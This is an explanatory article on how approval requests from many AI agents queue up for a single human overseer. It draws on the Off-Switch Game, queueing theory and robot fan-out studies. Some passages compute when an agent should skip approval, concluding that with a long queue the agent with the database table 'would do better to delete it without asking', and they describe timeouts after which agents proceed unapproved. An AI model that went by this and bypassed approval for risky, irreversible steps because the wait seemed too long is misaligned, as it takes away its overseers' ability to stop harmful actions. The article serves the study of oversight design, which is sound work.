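# Approval queues when one person supervises many autonomous agents

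## One person, many agents and a shared queue

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. It can edit files, run commands and send messages. Most agents still occasionally need a person to approve a risky step or settle something the instructions left open. When one person supervises several agents, the agents' requests form a queue, and each agent's wait depends on what the others have asked.

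Suppose two coding agents work for the same engineer, and both pause at 10:00 to ask a question. One asks whether it may delete an old database table, and the other asks which of two payment libraries to use. The engineer needs two minutes to read the background and answer each question, so the first agent gets its answer at 10:02 and the second at 10:04. The second agent waits twice as long, though its question is no harder, because the engineer spends the first two minutes on the other agent's question.

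The engineer here is the overseer, the person who answers the agents' requests. Each question is an approval request, whether the agent needs permission or direction. The reply time runs from when an agent sends a request to when it receives the answer, including the review itself. It is two minutes for the first agent and four for the second.

### How many agents people run at once

Most people who use agents still run one at a time. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured this in usage data from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. They counted two agents as simultaneous if their work in separate threads overlapped for at least 30 seconds, and they recorded the most agents each user had working at once in the week before June 11, 2026. About 64% of users on personal plans and 67% of users on business plans never had two agents working at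 once, and most of the others peaked at two. More than 10% of all users reach three or more at some point each week. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 10.7% kept to one agent at a time, and 28.6% had five or more running at some point in the week.

A weekly peak somewhat overstates use, since it counts a person who ran five agents for one minute on a Tuesday the same as a person who ran five all week. Measured by running time, the median OpenAI employee had Codex at work for 2.5 hours in total on June 11. For employees at the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, summed over parallel agents; OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) gives the more cautious figure of over 60. Seventy-one hours is about three agents running around the clock, or nine running through an eight-hour working day. Crowded queues are therefore a problem for a minority at present, and much of that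 minority works at AI companies, where usage is cheap and colleagues share their methods. Johnston and colleagues think OpenAI may show what use looks like once the obstacles to adoption are gone, though they do not regard it as typical.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied its own workforce and found that by August 2026 agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, the count includes only sessions that employees started themselves, adds up the hours of helper agents within each session, leaves out pauses longer than 30 minutes and assumes every employee works 40 hours a week. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for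 my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that an agent was waiting for a person during about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions.

The staff also could not keep up by reading everything. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, cites the study's estimates of how long a person would need to read a week's worth of agent output at 250 words a minute: 12 hours for marketing and communications, 43 for finance and accounting, and 424 for engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Engineers therefore depend heavily on what the agents flag, and the agents are poor at ranking it. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box in the same tone as a child with a bleeding finger. Hochstein, who writes about software and complex systems, attributes this to the agents' lack of a good picture of what the engineer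 is doing at that moment, which leaves them unable to judge when an interruption is worth it.

Some of Anthropic's staff have responded by building more automation, including an agent that triages other agents' requests. Wilmers and colleagues class this as "meta-work", along with writing instructions for agents and monitoring them. Meta-work's share of employees' interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%. Hochstein also points out, fairly, that the study does not discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. Any judgement about queues depends on whether they only leave agents idle, which may cost a company next to nothing, or also hold up work, which may cost it a great deal.

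### Why an agent would wait at all

An agent has a reason to join a queue only if it loses something by acting alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard account of that loss, using a model with one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action but is uncertain of its value to the human, U. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields zero. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

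A rational human lets the action through when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore gives the robot the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero. Its gain over the best it could do alone is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this gain is never negative when the human is rational, and that it is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks U could fall on either side of zero. The logic is that of free information: a truthful answer to a question cannot make a decision worse on average. In the cases they plot, the gain grows as the robot becomes less certain of U, and shrinks as the action comes to look clearly good or clearly bad.

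Suppose the agent that wants to delete the table estimates a 90% chance that the deletion is worth 10 units to the engineer and a 10% chance that it destroys something worth 50. Deleting it immediately is worth 9 − 5 = 4 units on average. Asking first is worth 9, because the engineer would block a harmful deletion, so the agent gains 5 units by asking.

This result depends on the human's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake, and who lets an action through with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). At β = 0 the human is perfectly rational, and as β grows the answers approach a coin toss. With β = 10, the engineer in the example would almost always block the harmful deletion but would also refuse the useful one about a quarter of the time, and the gain from asking would fall from 5 units to about 2.5. A robot that is sure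 what the human wants has no reason to defer to anyone who errs; their example is a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) takes a different approach and reaches a similar conclusion, that with an imperfectly rational human, the robot will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

An agent also has no reason to wait for an overseer who approves everything, since asking then has the same value as acting. Actual oversight may be close to this. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic takes the figure as a sign that review can become a habit, but grants that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. A careful reviewer would also approve most safe commands, so the approval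 rate alone doesn't show whether users are approving out of habit. Automatic approval is now the default on several Claude Code plans, where permission prompts are no longer the usual reason for an agent to stop.

The original game also leaves out delay, so an approved action is worth exactly as much as the same action taken at once, however long the human takes. This simplification is harmless for one robot with an attentive human, but not for a queue. If each minute of delay loses the engineer half a unit of value, the agent with the database table gains by asking only when it can expect an answer within ten minutes. With the error-prone engineer, that limit falls to about five minutes.

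### The arithmetic of a queue

Whether the answer comes within ten minutes depends on two rates. The arrival rate is the number of approval requests all the agents together send per hour. The review rate is the number the overseer could answer in an hour of uninterrupted work. The arrival rate divided by the review rate is the utilization, the share of the overseer's time spent answering requests. If requests arrive at irregular moments and utilization is 100% or more, the queue grows without limit.

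Below that point, the simplest formula in queueing theory gives the average wait:

mean reply time = 1 / (review rate − arrival rate).

The formula follows from two relations between the mean reply time and L, the average number of requests ahead of a new one. First, a new request must wait through one review for each request ahead of it and then its own, so the mean reply time is L + 1 reviews long. Second, L equals the arrival rate times the mean reply time, by Little's law, which holds for almost any queue. For example, if 20 requests arrive each hour and each stays for a tenth of an hour, then on average two are present at any moment. If W is the mean reply time in hours, the two relations combine into review rate × W = arrival rate × W + 1, and solving for W gives the formula.

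The formula holds under fairly strict conditions. Requests must arrive independently, at a steady average rate that does not depend on the length of the queue. Review times must follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The overseer must take requests in the order they arrive and always be available, and no agent can give up waiting. Some of these conditions matter more than others. If every review took the same time, an agent's time in line would be half as long, but it would still rise sharply as utilization neared 100%.

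As a running example for the formula, suppose a review takes 2 minutes on average, so the overseer can answer 30 requests an hour, and an agent works for 18 minutes between requests. Researchers who study human supervision of robots call the 2 minutes the interaction time, which the overseer spends on one agent's request, and the 18 minutes the neglect time, when the agent works usefully before it needs the overseer again. Both numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. The longest runs in practice are well over 18 minutes. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes top users who let the agent work for more than forty minutes.

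Suppose first that the agents carry on with other work while they wait, so each one sends a request every 18 minutes however long approval takes.

| Agents | Requests per hour | Utilization | Mean reply time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 11% | 2.25 minutes |
| 3 | 10 | 33% | 3 minutes |
| 5 | 16.7 | 56% | 4.5 minutes |
| 6 | 20 | 67% | 6 minutes |
| 7 | 23.3 | 78% | 9 minutes |
| 8 | 26.7 | 89% | 18 minutes |
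| 9 | 30 | 100% | grows without limit |

With three agents, queueing adds only a minute to each review. With six, the average request takes six minutes, including four in line, even though the overseer is free for a third of the day. These waits come from irregular timing. Requests bunch up, and the overseer can't use quiet periods to answer questions that agents haven't asked yet. If a request arrived exactly every three minutes and took exactly two to answer, none would have to wait.

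The eighth agent doubles the reply time for the seven already there. Queueing theorists and economists call the extra waiting that one request imposes on other agents a congestion cost. This extra waiting is enough to change whether an agent should ask. The agent with the database table gains by asking if the answer comes within ten minutes. It should therefore ask when the overseer has seven agents but not when there are eight, even though its own uncertainty and the engineer's judgement are the same in both cases.

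### Agents that stop and agents that carry on

Many agents stop work when they ask a question and wait for the answer. Each then works for another 18 minutes before sending its next request, so the time between its requests is 18 minutes plus the reply time. Slower replies therefore make requests less frequent. Nine such agents can never have more than nine requests outstanding, so the overseer's queue can get long but cannot grow without limit. Queueing theorists call this a finite-source queue. For these agents, the formula above overstates the delay, and does so badly when utilization is high.

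Carrying on while waiting for approval is usually better for the single agent, which can write tests or work on another file, though work based on a guess about the answer may have to be undone. For the overseer, the more important difference is that an agent that carries on keeps sending requests at the same pace however far behind the overseer has fallen, whereas pausing would slow the requests. People can also offset that slowdown by starting more agents. Codex lets a user start a new agent in a separate thread while others are busy, and a person who sees several agents idle may well do so.

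The running example also helps interpret the 80% figure from Anthropic. If an agent works for 18 minutes and that is only a fifth of its time, it spends the other 72 minutes waiting. An overseer who stayed at the desk could answer 45 requests in those 90 minutes, so it would take about 45 agents to make each one wait that long. Few people run close to that many. Much of the waiting at Anthropic probably has little to do with agents queueing behind one another. People go to meetings and go home, and an agent that has finished its task also waits for a person to give it the next one. So although the figure is good evidence that attention is scarce, it is weak evidence of how much of the delay comes from agents sharing one person's attention.

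### Four views of the limit

There are four broad views of what limits an overseer with many agents. The first is that one person can keep only a certain number of agents usefully at work. This number, called the fan-out, depends on how long an agent can work unattended (neglect time) and how long the person must spend on it each time (interaction time). The second is that the limit is reply time. On this view there is no fixed maximum number of agents, but each one added lengthens the wait for a reply, until waiting is no longer worthwhile. A third, more hopeful view is that timeouts can keep the queue short if each agent waits only for a set time and then takes a fallback action, such as dropping the step or going ahead unapproved. The opposing view is that agents that decide for themselves when to ask for approval will crowd the overseer, because each considers its own wait but ignores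 the delay it causes the others.

The disagreement is sharpest over timeouts. An agent can work out how long to wait from the reply times it has seen, much as the agent with the database table arrived at ten minutes. The central question is whether the timeouts that are best for each agent overload the overseer they share.

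## The first view: capacity is a number of agents

Anyone who sets up a team of agents has to decide how many to start, and a count answers that question directly. Before drone companies can fly large fleets in ordinary airspace, they need to know how many aircraft one person can manage without mental overload, which DroneLife (2026) identifies as the core problem. Since the early 2000s, robotics researchers have tried to predict this number from neglect time and interaction time, both of which a designer can measure on a single robot before the team exists. The measurements also show what to improve, since a team can grow only if the robots need help less often or the help takes less time.

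The robots in these studies stop or wander off course, and a person has to notice and redirect them. They rarely ask for permission, but the same arithmetic applies to approval requests, because in both cases each agent takes up some of one person's time and then works alone for a while.

### How performance decays under neglect

An agent that stops to ask has an obvious neglect time, because its useful work ends when it sends the request. Many robots instead perform gradually worse while unattended. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues therefore start from a robot's performance at each moment. For a robot driving to a goal in a maze, this is how fast it closes the remaining distance, as a fraction of the rate it could achieve at top speed. One curve shows how performance decays after the person turns away,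 and another shows how it recovers once the person comes back. There is usually a lag before recovery, during which performance may keep falling while the person works out what the robot has been doing.

The designer then chooses a minimum acceptable performance. Neglect time is the average time a robot can go unattended before its performance drops below that minimum, and interaction time is the average time the person needs to bring it back to its peak. Crandall and colleagues call these two times together the robot's neglect tolerance. Both depend on the chosen minimum. With a lower minimum, robots need less frequent visits, so one person can supervise more of them, but each performs worse on average. Neglect time also depends on the surroundings, because clutter and side passages make an unattended robot fail sooner.

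To measure the curves, Crandall and colleagues had 40 students drive simulated robots, then switch to other work for a set time, either a second robot or two-digit sums. Some students steered with a joystick, some told the robot what to do at the next junction, and some set waypoints. In moderately complex mazes, robots with waypoints were still working at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds of neglect. Robots under joystick or junction-by-junction control were making almost no progress by then.

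A smaller test used a real robot in a condemned building, with Tetris as the distraction. The result was less one-sided, and the better method depended on how much else the person had to do. Junction-by-junction control reached higher performance but declined faster, partly because the robot could not always locate itself exactly and misplaced its waypoints.

### Predicting a team from its members

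On this account, a team is feasible if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with all the other robots. In the running example, one agent's 18 minutes of neglect time is enough for nine 2-minute reviews of other agents. The overseer can therefore manage ten agents, including the original one.

Crandall and colleagues predict a team's performance by adding up the average performance of its members. They choose the minimum for each robot that makes the total as high as possible while keeping the team feasible. To test this, they measured 13 people using two control methods, the junction-by-junction method and a more automated one in which the robot plans its own exploration. Another 24 people then managed teams of three robots, in all four mixes of the two methods, until they had collected nine goals.

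The predicted completion times were mostly close to the observed ones and ranked the teams in almost the right order. However, the predicted times were much too long for teams with two or three junction-by-junction robots in the more complex mazes. Participants with these teams had too much to do, so they stationed the robots in different regions and moved one only when a goal appeared near it. The method treats robots as independent and cannot account for such tactics.

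This is good evidence for treating capacity as a number of agents, because measurements from one group of people predicted how another group would do with teams the first group had never managed. But the teams were small, and each combination of team and maze had only 9 to 15 runs.

The feasibility test can also be too strict when agents differ. Suppose one agent in the running example can work alone for only 10 minutes. Five 2-minute reviews of other agents fit into that time, so the test allows a team of six. But the overseer could review this agent more often than the rest, spending 2 minutes in every 12 on it, or a sixth of their time. Each ordinary agent takes a tenth, which leaves enough time for eight of them. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* (Mau, 2007) found that when robots differ or their tasks vary in length, the largest team a person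 can manage is at least as big as fan-out predicts, and sometimes bigger.

### Attention demand and the fan-out equation

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), arrive at the same count from the person's side. They define a robot's attention demand as the share of a person's time that it takes up:

attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time).

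The rest of the person's time is free time, and fan-out is one divided by the attention demand. An agent in the running example has an attention demand of 2/20, or 10%. A person supervising one such agent has 90% of the day free, and fan-out is ten.

Free time is useful mainly because researchers can estimate it. They give the person a side task, such as mental arithmetic, and measure how much of it the person completes. A better interface may not get a robot to its goal any sooner, because the robot still moves at the same speed, but the person will solve more sums in the meantime.

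Olsen and Goodrich warn against aiming only to lengthen neglect time. A slower robot takes longer to run into trouble, so its neglect time rises even though it performs worse. A robot that accepted instructions in formal logic might run unattended for much longer, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that its attention demand would rise. A coding agent has the same problem if it runs for hours but needs a specification that takes all morning to write.

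In *Fan-out* itself, the paper that gave the equation its usual form, the count is

fan-out = activity time / interaction time.

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood define activity time as how long a robot makes progress after an instruction, whether or not anyone is watching. If a person moves from robot to robot without a break, and each 2-minute interaction produces 18 minutes of activity, then an average of nine robots are active at once.

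Activity time differs from neglect time because a robot may also be active while the person deals with it. Olsen and Wood write O for the overlap, the share of the interaction during which the robot keeps working, so that activity time = O × interaction time + neglect time. Dividing by the interaction time gives

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + O.

A car is almost always moving while its driver steers, so O is close to 1. Its neglect time is close to zero, so a person can drive only one car at a time. A factory robot stands still during setup, so O is 0, but it then runs for days or months, so its fan-out is large.

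This overlap explains why some papers give fan-out as the ratio of neglect time to interaction time and others add one to that ratio. In the running example, if agents stop during review, the overlap is 0 and fan-out is nine, although the overseer is still responsible for ten agents, nine at work and one under review. If agents keep working during review, the overlap is 1 and fan-out is ten, because all ten are active.

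### The maze races

The equation is hard to test because most of an interaction takes place in the person's head. Olsen and Wood therefore measured activity time and fan-out, and divided activity time by fan-out. They called the result interaction effort because they did not want to claim it was an exact time. If the equation is right, robots with very different abilities should have the same interaction effort as long as the controls are the same.

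Players guided robots through a simulated maze that stayed hidden until a robot explored it. They dragged a marker to where they wanted each robot to go. A "simple" robot headed straight for the marker and stopped at the first obstacle. A "bounce" robot slid off obstacles as long as it could get closer to the marker. A "plan" robot detected obstacles within a certain radius and worked out a path around them.

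In early trials some paid volunteers hardly tried, so Olsen and Wood turned the test into races with cash prizes. Eight people sat at identical workstations and ran eight races each, looking for ten targets. Each player had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and fan-out was the average number active. Two further competitions repeated the races with fewer obstacles and with a smaller screen. The table gives fan-out, with the computed interaction effort in brackets.

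| Robot | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, small screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 (3.06) | 1.84 (2.88) | 1.12 (4.48) |
| Bounce | 2.94 (2.77) | 3.36 (3.38) | 2.47 (3.47) |
| Plan | 5.11 (2.88) | 9.09 (2.69) | 3.97 (3.63) |

In the original maze, fan-out more than tripled from the simple robots to the plan robots, while interaction effort stayed close to 3. With fewer obstacles, players kept more than nine plan robots active, and the differences in effort were again not statistically significant. Eight players are too few to show that the efforts were equal, but they varied by only about 10% in the original maze, which would be a surprising coincidence if the equation were badly wrong.

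The easier maze also shows that fan-out doesn't depend on the robot alone, since it rose from about five to about nine with the same plan robots. Samantha Emerson, who leads research on drone supervision under a NASA contract, similarly argues in DroneLife that the right ratio depends on the surrounding air traffic, the size of the area and the operator's role, as well as on the number of aircraft.

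On the small screen, players had to scroll, and interaction effort rose for every type of robot. That fits the equation, since worse controls should require more effort. But effort rose by 46% for simple robots and by only about 25% for the others, although all three types had the same controls. Olsen and Wood's explanation is that, with a fan-out of barely one, players were steering a single robot almost constantly and doing little planning, which is a different activity from supervising a team.

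A final competition changed the robots' speed but kept their intelligence and controls the same. A faster robot reaches the next obstacle sooner, so its activity time falls. For Bounce robots, fan-out fell from 4.44 at the lowest speed to 1.62 at the highest, and interaction effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Players spent nearly 40% more effort on each interaction when they had four or five robots moving than when they had one or two. The number of robots apparently affected interaction time, although the equation assumes it does not.

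### Why each robot takes longer in a larger team

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts. The person first monitors the robots and selects one that needs help. The person then switches context, recalling what this robot was trying to do and finding out what has gone wrong. The third part is solving the problem, and the fourth is expressing the solution as a command.

Solving a robot's problem and giving it a command should take about as long with ten robots as with two. Selection takes longer with ten because there are more robots to look over, and context switching takes longer because their situations vary more and the person has had time to forget each one. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that context switching limits fan-out more than the other steps do, however capable the robots become.

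Software can choose the next robot so that the person doesn't have to. If it shows the robots in fixed rotation, a robot in trouble has to wait its turn. If it ranks them by apparent need, a robot with a broken wheel may keep coming up when the best course is to abandon it. The person still has to switch context with either method, and ranking may make the switch take longer because the person does not know why the software picked that robot.

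If reviews in the running example took 40% longer in a full team, 2.8 minutes instead of 2, the overseer could supervise about seven agents instead of ten. A designer who timed reviews with only one agent would miss this drop.

### How long the person trusts the robot

Neglect time is also harder to measure than it looks. Olsen and Wood first placed a robot at a random spot, gave it a random goal, and timed how long it ran before getting stuck. The results were consistently too high. Videotapes showed that players redirected robots well before the robots reached a dead end, and set them shorter trips than they could have managed. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which they measured during actual play.

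*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) deals with the problem by splitting neglect time into the time a robot can actually operate without help and the time the person estimates it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out. How close a team comes to that limit depends on how accurately the person estimates that ability.

Suppose the engineer in the running example doesn't trust the agents and checks each one after 8 minutes, though they could work for 18. Only four other 2-minute checks fit in between, so the engineer can supervise five agents, half as many as would be possible with 18-minute intervals. If the engineer trusts the agents too much and comes back after 40 minutes, each one has been idle for 22 of them.

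In their experiment, Perkins and colleagues found that the two most common fan-out models both overestimated the number of robots people managed, and that the new model came closer. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), a follow-up in a different test setting, confirmed the improvement and found that the new model stays within a limit after correction for measurement error, while the older ones do not. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) reports that the new model was significantly more accurate across three experiments.

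The new model weakens the claim that a designer can find how many robots one person can supervise by testing the robot alone, since that test gives only the upper limit. Capacity in the model is still a number of agents, but people may be able to raise it by learning what their agents can and cannot do, even if the agents don't improve.

### One person and a hundred robots

Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (2010), report that the range in practice runs from two or three operators for one robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots. A later field trial went far beyond 16 robots per operator. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker conclude emphatically that one person can.

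The trial took place in November 2021 at a US Army training site, as part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A "swarm commander" in a virtual reality headset sent ground robots and small drones through a mock town to gather information and deal with simulated threats. In one shift, a single commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated.

Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm used these to estimate their workload every five seconds. It classed about 3% of the estimates (377 of 12,181) as overload. The share was 16% during an intense period when visitors were watching the shift with 103 vehicles and the team was trying to keep as many vehicles moving as possible.

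These figures need some caution because there were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system. The headset also had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload using average values from a model of another task, although one commander considered vision the heaviest part of the job.

More importantly, the commanders seldom dealt with vehicles one at a time. They launched mission plans prepared in advance, or ordered a tactic such as surveying a building, and software chose which vehicles would carry it out. Drones returned to base without instructions when they finished, and blocked vehicles first tried to free themselves. According to *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*, fan-out applies to independent robots, where each one adds to the person's effort, but a single command to a whole group takes the same effort however many robots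 are in it.

The commanders' accounts support this explanation. One felt "red lined" when he could not trust the software to allocate vehicles and had to keep writing explicit commands. Once, he had to pick out the simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one near the safety crew. Both commanders said that choosing individual vehicles added to their workload.

Approval requests resemble these hand-picked commands, because each one concerns a particular step by a particular agent. An overseer can approve a whole category of actions at once, which is closer to commanding a swarm, but then no longer looks at each case. Perkins finds a similar trade-off with robots. Group commands allow larger teams, but the operator sees less of what each robot is doing and has less control over it. The hundred-robot result is therefore weak evidence of how many separate approval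 requests one person can handle.

### What the averages leave out

All versions of fan-out use average times, and they are exact only if each agent needs attention just as the overseer becomes free. Whetten and colleagues assume such timing in their simulation, where the operator turns to a robot the moment its performance reaches the minimum and leaves it the moment it has recovered. They call this assumption a severe limitation because people rarely behave that way.

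Irregular timing reduces the number of agents at work in the running example. Suppose ten agents stop whenever they send a request, and that both working times and review times vary randomly, with many short ones and a few long ones. The standard formula for a finite-source queue then gives an average of 7.5 agents at work, whereas fan-out predicts nine. By the same formula, the overseer is idle about a sixth of the time, so an eleventh agent would still be worth adding and would raise the average to 7.9. This is one way to reconcile Mau's finding that fan-out can understate the largest useful team with the finding by Perkins and colleagues that it overstates how many robots people keep active.

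Supervising more agents is also not always better. In an experiment by Whetten and colleagues, 48 people searched for simulated bombs and mines, alone or in pairs. In the harder version of the task, people in pairs each kept over a third fewer robots active than people working alone, but they reported less mental work and answered 42% more questions on a side task. Whetten and colleagues conclude that lower fan-out need not mean lower performance. The evidence for this is mixed. Each person in a pair also found little more than half as many mines as a person working alone, though this may be because the remaining mines were harder to find. But simulations by Whetten and colleagues also suggest that operators may do better below their maximum capacity.

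The more basic objection is that fan-out does not measure how long an agent waits. It is a ratio of two times, so the minutes cancel out. Ten agents that work for 18 minutes and need 2-minute reviews have the same fan-out as ten that work for 54 minutes and need 6-minute reviews. Under the random timing above, the mean reply time is about 6 minutes with the short reviews and 18 with the long ones. Later researchers have added waiting time to the equation.

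That difference can determine whether an agent should ask. If reviews take 2 minutes, the agent with the database table and the ten-minute limit should ask, even in a team of ten. If they take 6 minutes, it should ask when it has the overseer to itself but not when it shares the overseer with nine others, even though one person can manage all ten according to fan-out.

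## The second view: capacity is a reply time

The second view includes waiting time, which fan-out leaves out. It treats the overseer as a server in queueing theory, which handles one request at a time while the rest wait. Because some requests can wait longer than others, one overseer may have too many agents to answer urgent questions in time but still have spare capacity for less urgent ones.

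### One worker and many machines

The mathematics comes from factories. A textile machine runs by itself until its thread runs out, then waits for a worker to replace the spool. Giving each worker more machines reduces the worker's idle time but leaves the machines idle for longer. Iversen (2015), in *Teletraffic engineering and network planning*, traces the problem to the Russian mathematician Gnedenko, who considered it in 1933, and says it became widely known through a 1947 paper by Conny Palm, a Swedish engineer. H. Ashcroft published a paper in 1950 on the productivity of several machines tended by one operator. Computer engineers later used Palm's model for terminals that share a mainframe, where each user thinks for a while, sends a command and waits for the result.

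An agent that stops whenever it asks for approval behaves like one of these machines. Its neglect time corresponds to how long the machine runs on one spool, and its interaction time corresponds to how long the worker takes to change the spool. So Palm's model describes the finite-source queue that such agents form.

The mean reply time follows from Little's law, applied to the agent's whole cycle of working and waiting. Suppose N agents share an overseer who answers X requests a minute, the throughput. Every agent is always somewhere in the cycle, and X of them complete it each minute, so one cycle takes N/X minutes on average. An agent spends the neglect time working and the rest of the cycle waiting for its reply. Therefore

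mean reply time = N / throughput − neglect time.

In the running example, where an agent works for 18 minutes and a review takes 2, an overseer with ten agents answers about 25 requests an hour. Each agent then completes a cycle every 24 minutes and spends 6 of those minutes waiting for a reply.

Finding the throughput takes more work. An overseer who was never idle would answer 30 requests an hour, but sometimes all the agents are working and there is nothing to answer. If r is the neglect time divided by the interaction time, 9 in the example, Palm's model gives

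share of time idle = (r^N / N!) / (1 + r + r²/2! + … + r^N / N!).

Each term in the denominator is proportional to how often a given number of agents, from none to all N, is at work. The numerator is the term for all N at work, the only case in which the overseer has no requests. For ten agents the formula gives 17%, so the overseer is busy 83% of the time and answers about 25 requests an hour, compared with 30 if always busy.

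| Agents | Utilization | Mean reply time | Agents at work, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2 minutes | 0.9 |
| 5 | 48% | 3 minutes | 4.3 |
| 8 | 71% | 4.5 minutes | 6.4 |
| 10 | 83% | 6 minutes | 7.5 |
| 13 | 95% | 9.5 minutes | 8.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 12.6 minutes | 8.8 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 22 minutes | 9.0 |

The mean reply time is 18 minutes when eight agents keep working after they ask, and 4.5 minutes when all eight stop. The agent with the database table and the ten-minute limit should therefore ask if its team has up to 13 agents that stop, or up to seven that keep working.

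Iversen shows that when review times follow an exponential distribution, working times affect these averages only through their mean. The averages are the same whether every agent works for exactly 18 minutes or some stop after one minute and others after an hour, as long as the mean is still 18 minutes. The order in which the overseer takes requests doesn't change the mean reply time either, provided the overseer never sits idle while a request waits and doesn't pick out the quick requests. But the model assumes that agents send their requests independently, without bursts.

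### Past the saturation point

Even without the idle-time formula, simple arithmetic puts limits on the reply time. An overseer who takes 2 minutes per review needs at least 40 minutes to answer 20 agents once each. If each agent works for 18 of those minutes, it must wait for the other 22. *Bounds on Performance*, a textbook chapter on computer systems, derives this lower limit in general form:

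mean reply time ≥ N × interaction time − neglect time.

The reply time also cannot be shorter than one review. In the worst case, each agent finds all the others ahead of it and waits for N reviews, so the mean for 20 agents lies between 22 and 40 minutes. The model gives almost exactly 22. According to *Bounds on Performance*, these limits assume only that the time needed to serve a request does not depend on how many others are in the system. If reviews take longer in larger teams, as they did for Olsen and Wood's players, a limit based on the review time measured with one agent will be too low.

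The two lower limits meet when N = 1 + neglect time / interaction time, which is ten in the running example. Iversen calls this the saturation point, and it is also the fan-out number, counting the agent under review. With up to ten agents, perfectly timed requests could in principle prevent any queue, but an eleventh agent makes some queueing unavoidable.

With ordinary, irregular timing, the change is gradual. A sixth agent adds about 0.4 minutes to everyone's mean reply time, an eleventh adds 1 minute, and a twenty-first adds nearly 2 minutes, the length of a full review. By then the overseer has no idle time, so the new agent's requests only delay the others', and the average number of agents at work stays at nine.

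Shorter reviews help greatly in this range because each one reduces the wait for every agent in line. With 20 agents, cutting the average review from 2 minutes to 1.5 would reduce the mean reply time from 22 minutes to about 12. A designer would have to raise the agents' neglect time from 18 minutes to 28 to get nearly the same reduction by making them more independent.

A change that speeds up one part of a system can lengthen response times if it slows the bottleneck. *Bounds on Performance* describes an insurance company that needed faster computers at 20 sites and expected one model to improve performance by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The new machine's faster disk cut the total time needed for each request from 8.6 seconds to 7.0, but the time needed on the processor, which was the bottleneck, rose from 4.6 seconds to 5.1. With 20 terminals in use and users pausing for 60 seconds between requests,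 the minimum average response time would have risen from 32 seconds to 42. Further tests confirmed that the new machine was slower once about fifteen terminals were active. A tool for agents could fail in the same way if it prepared each request faster but gave the engineer more to read.

Whether a team should grow to the saturation point or past it depends on whose time costs more. Iversen gives the example of a computer shared by terminals whose users think for 30 times as long as the computer takes to answer. At 31 terminals, the saturation point, the computer is idle 11.4% of the time, and each terminal also spends 11.4% of its time in line. If an idle minute of the computer costs 100 times as much as an idle minute of a terminal, the cheapest number of terminals is about 45.

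The same trade-off applies to an engineer, whose time usually costs far more than an agent's. At the 100-to-1 ratio, the cheapest team in the running example has 15 agents, 50% more than fan-out allows. The mean reply time is then 12.6 minutes, so the agent with the database table would do better to delete it without asking. A company that sizes its teams to keep its engineers busy may therefore have queues too long for some requests to be worth making.

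### Waiting for someone to notice

So far we have assumed that the overseer knows about every request as soon as an agent sends it. But people who supervise vehicles often have to notice for themselves that one needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore distinguish three waits. A vehicle waits while the operator works out what to do about it and sends the command. Before that, it may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another vehicle. It may also wait because the operator has lost "situation awareness", the psychologists' term for perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

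The interaction time already includes the wait for a solution. Cummings and Mitchell add the other two to it in the original fan-out equation:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + queue wait + unnoticed wait) + 1.

They tested the formula with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences within set times. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, but the operator had to change the plan when threats or targets changed, and usually had to order each drone to arm and fire. After at least 90 minutes of training, everyone completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

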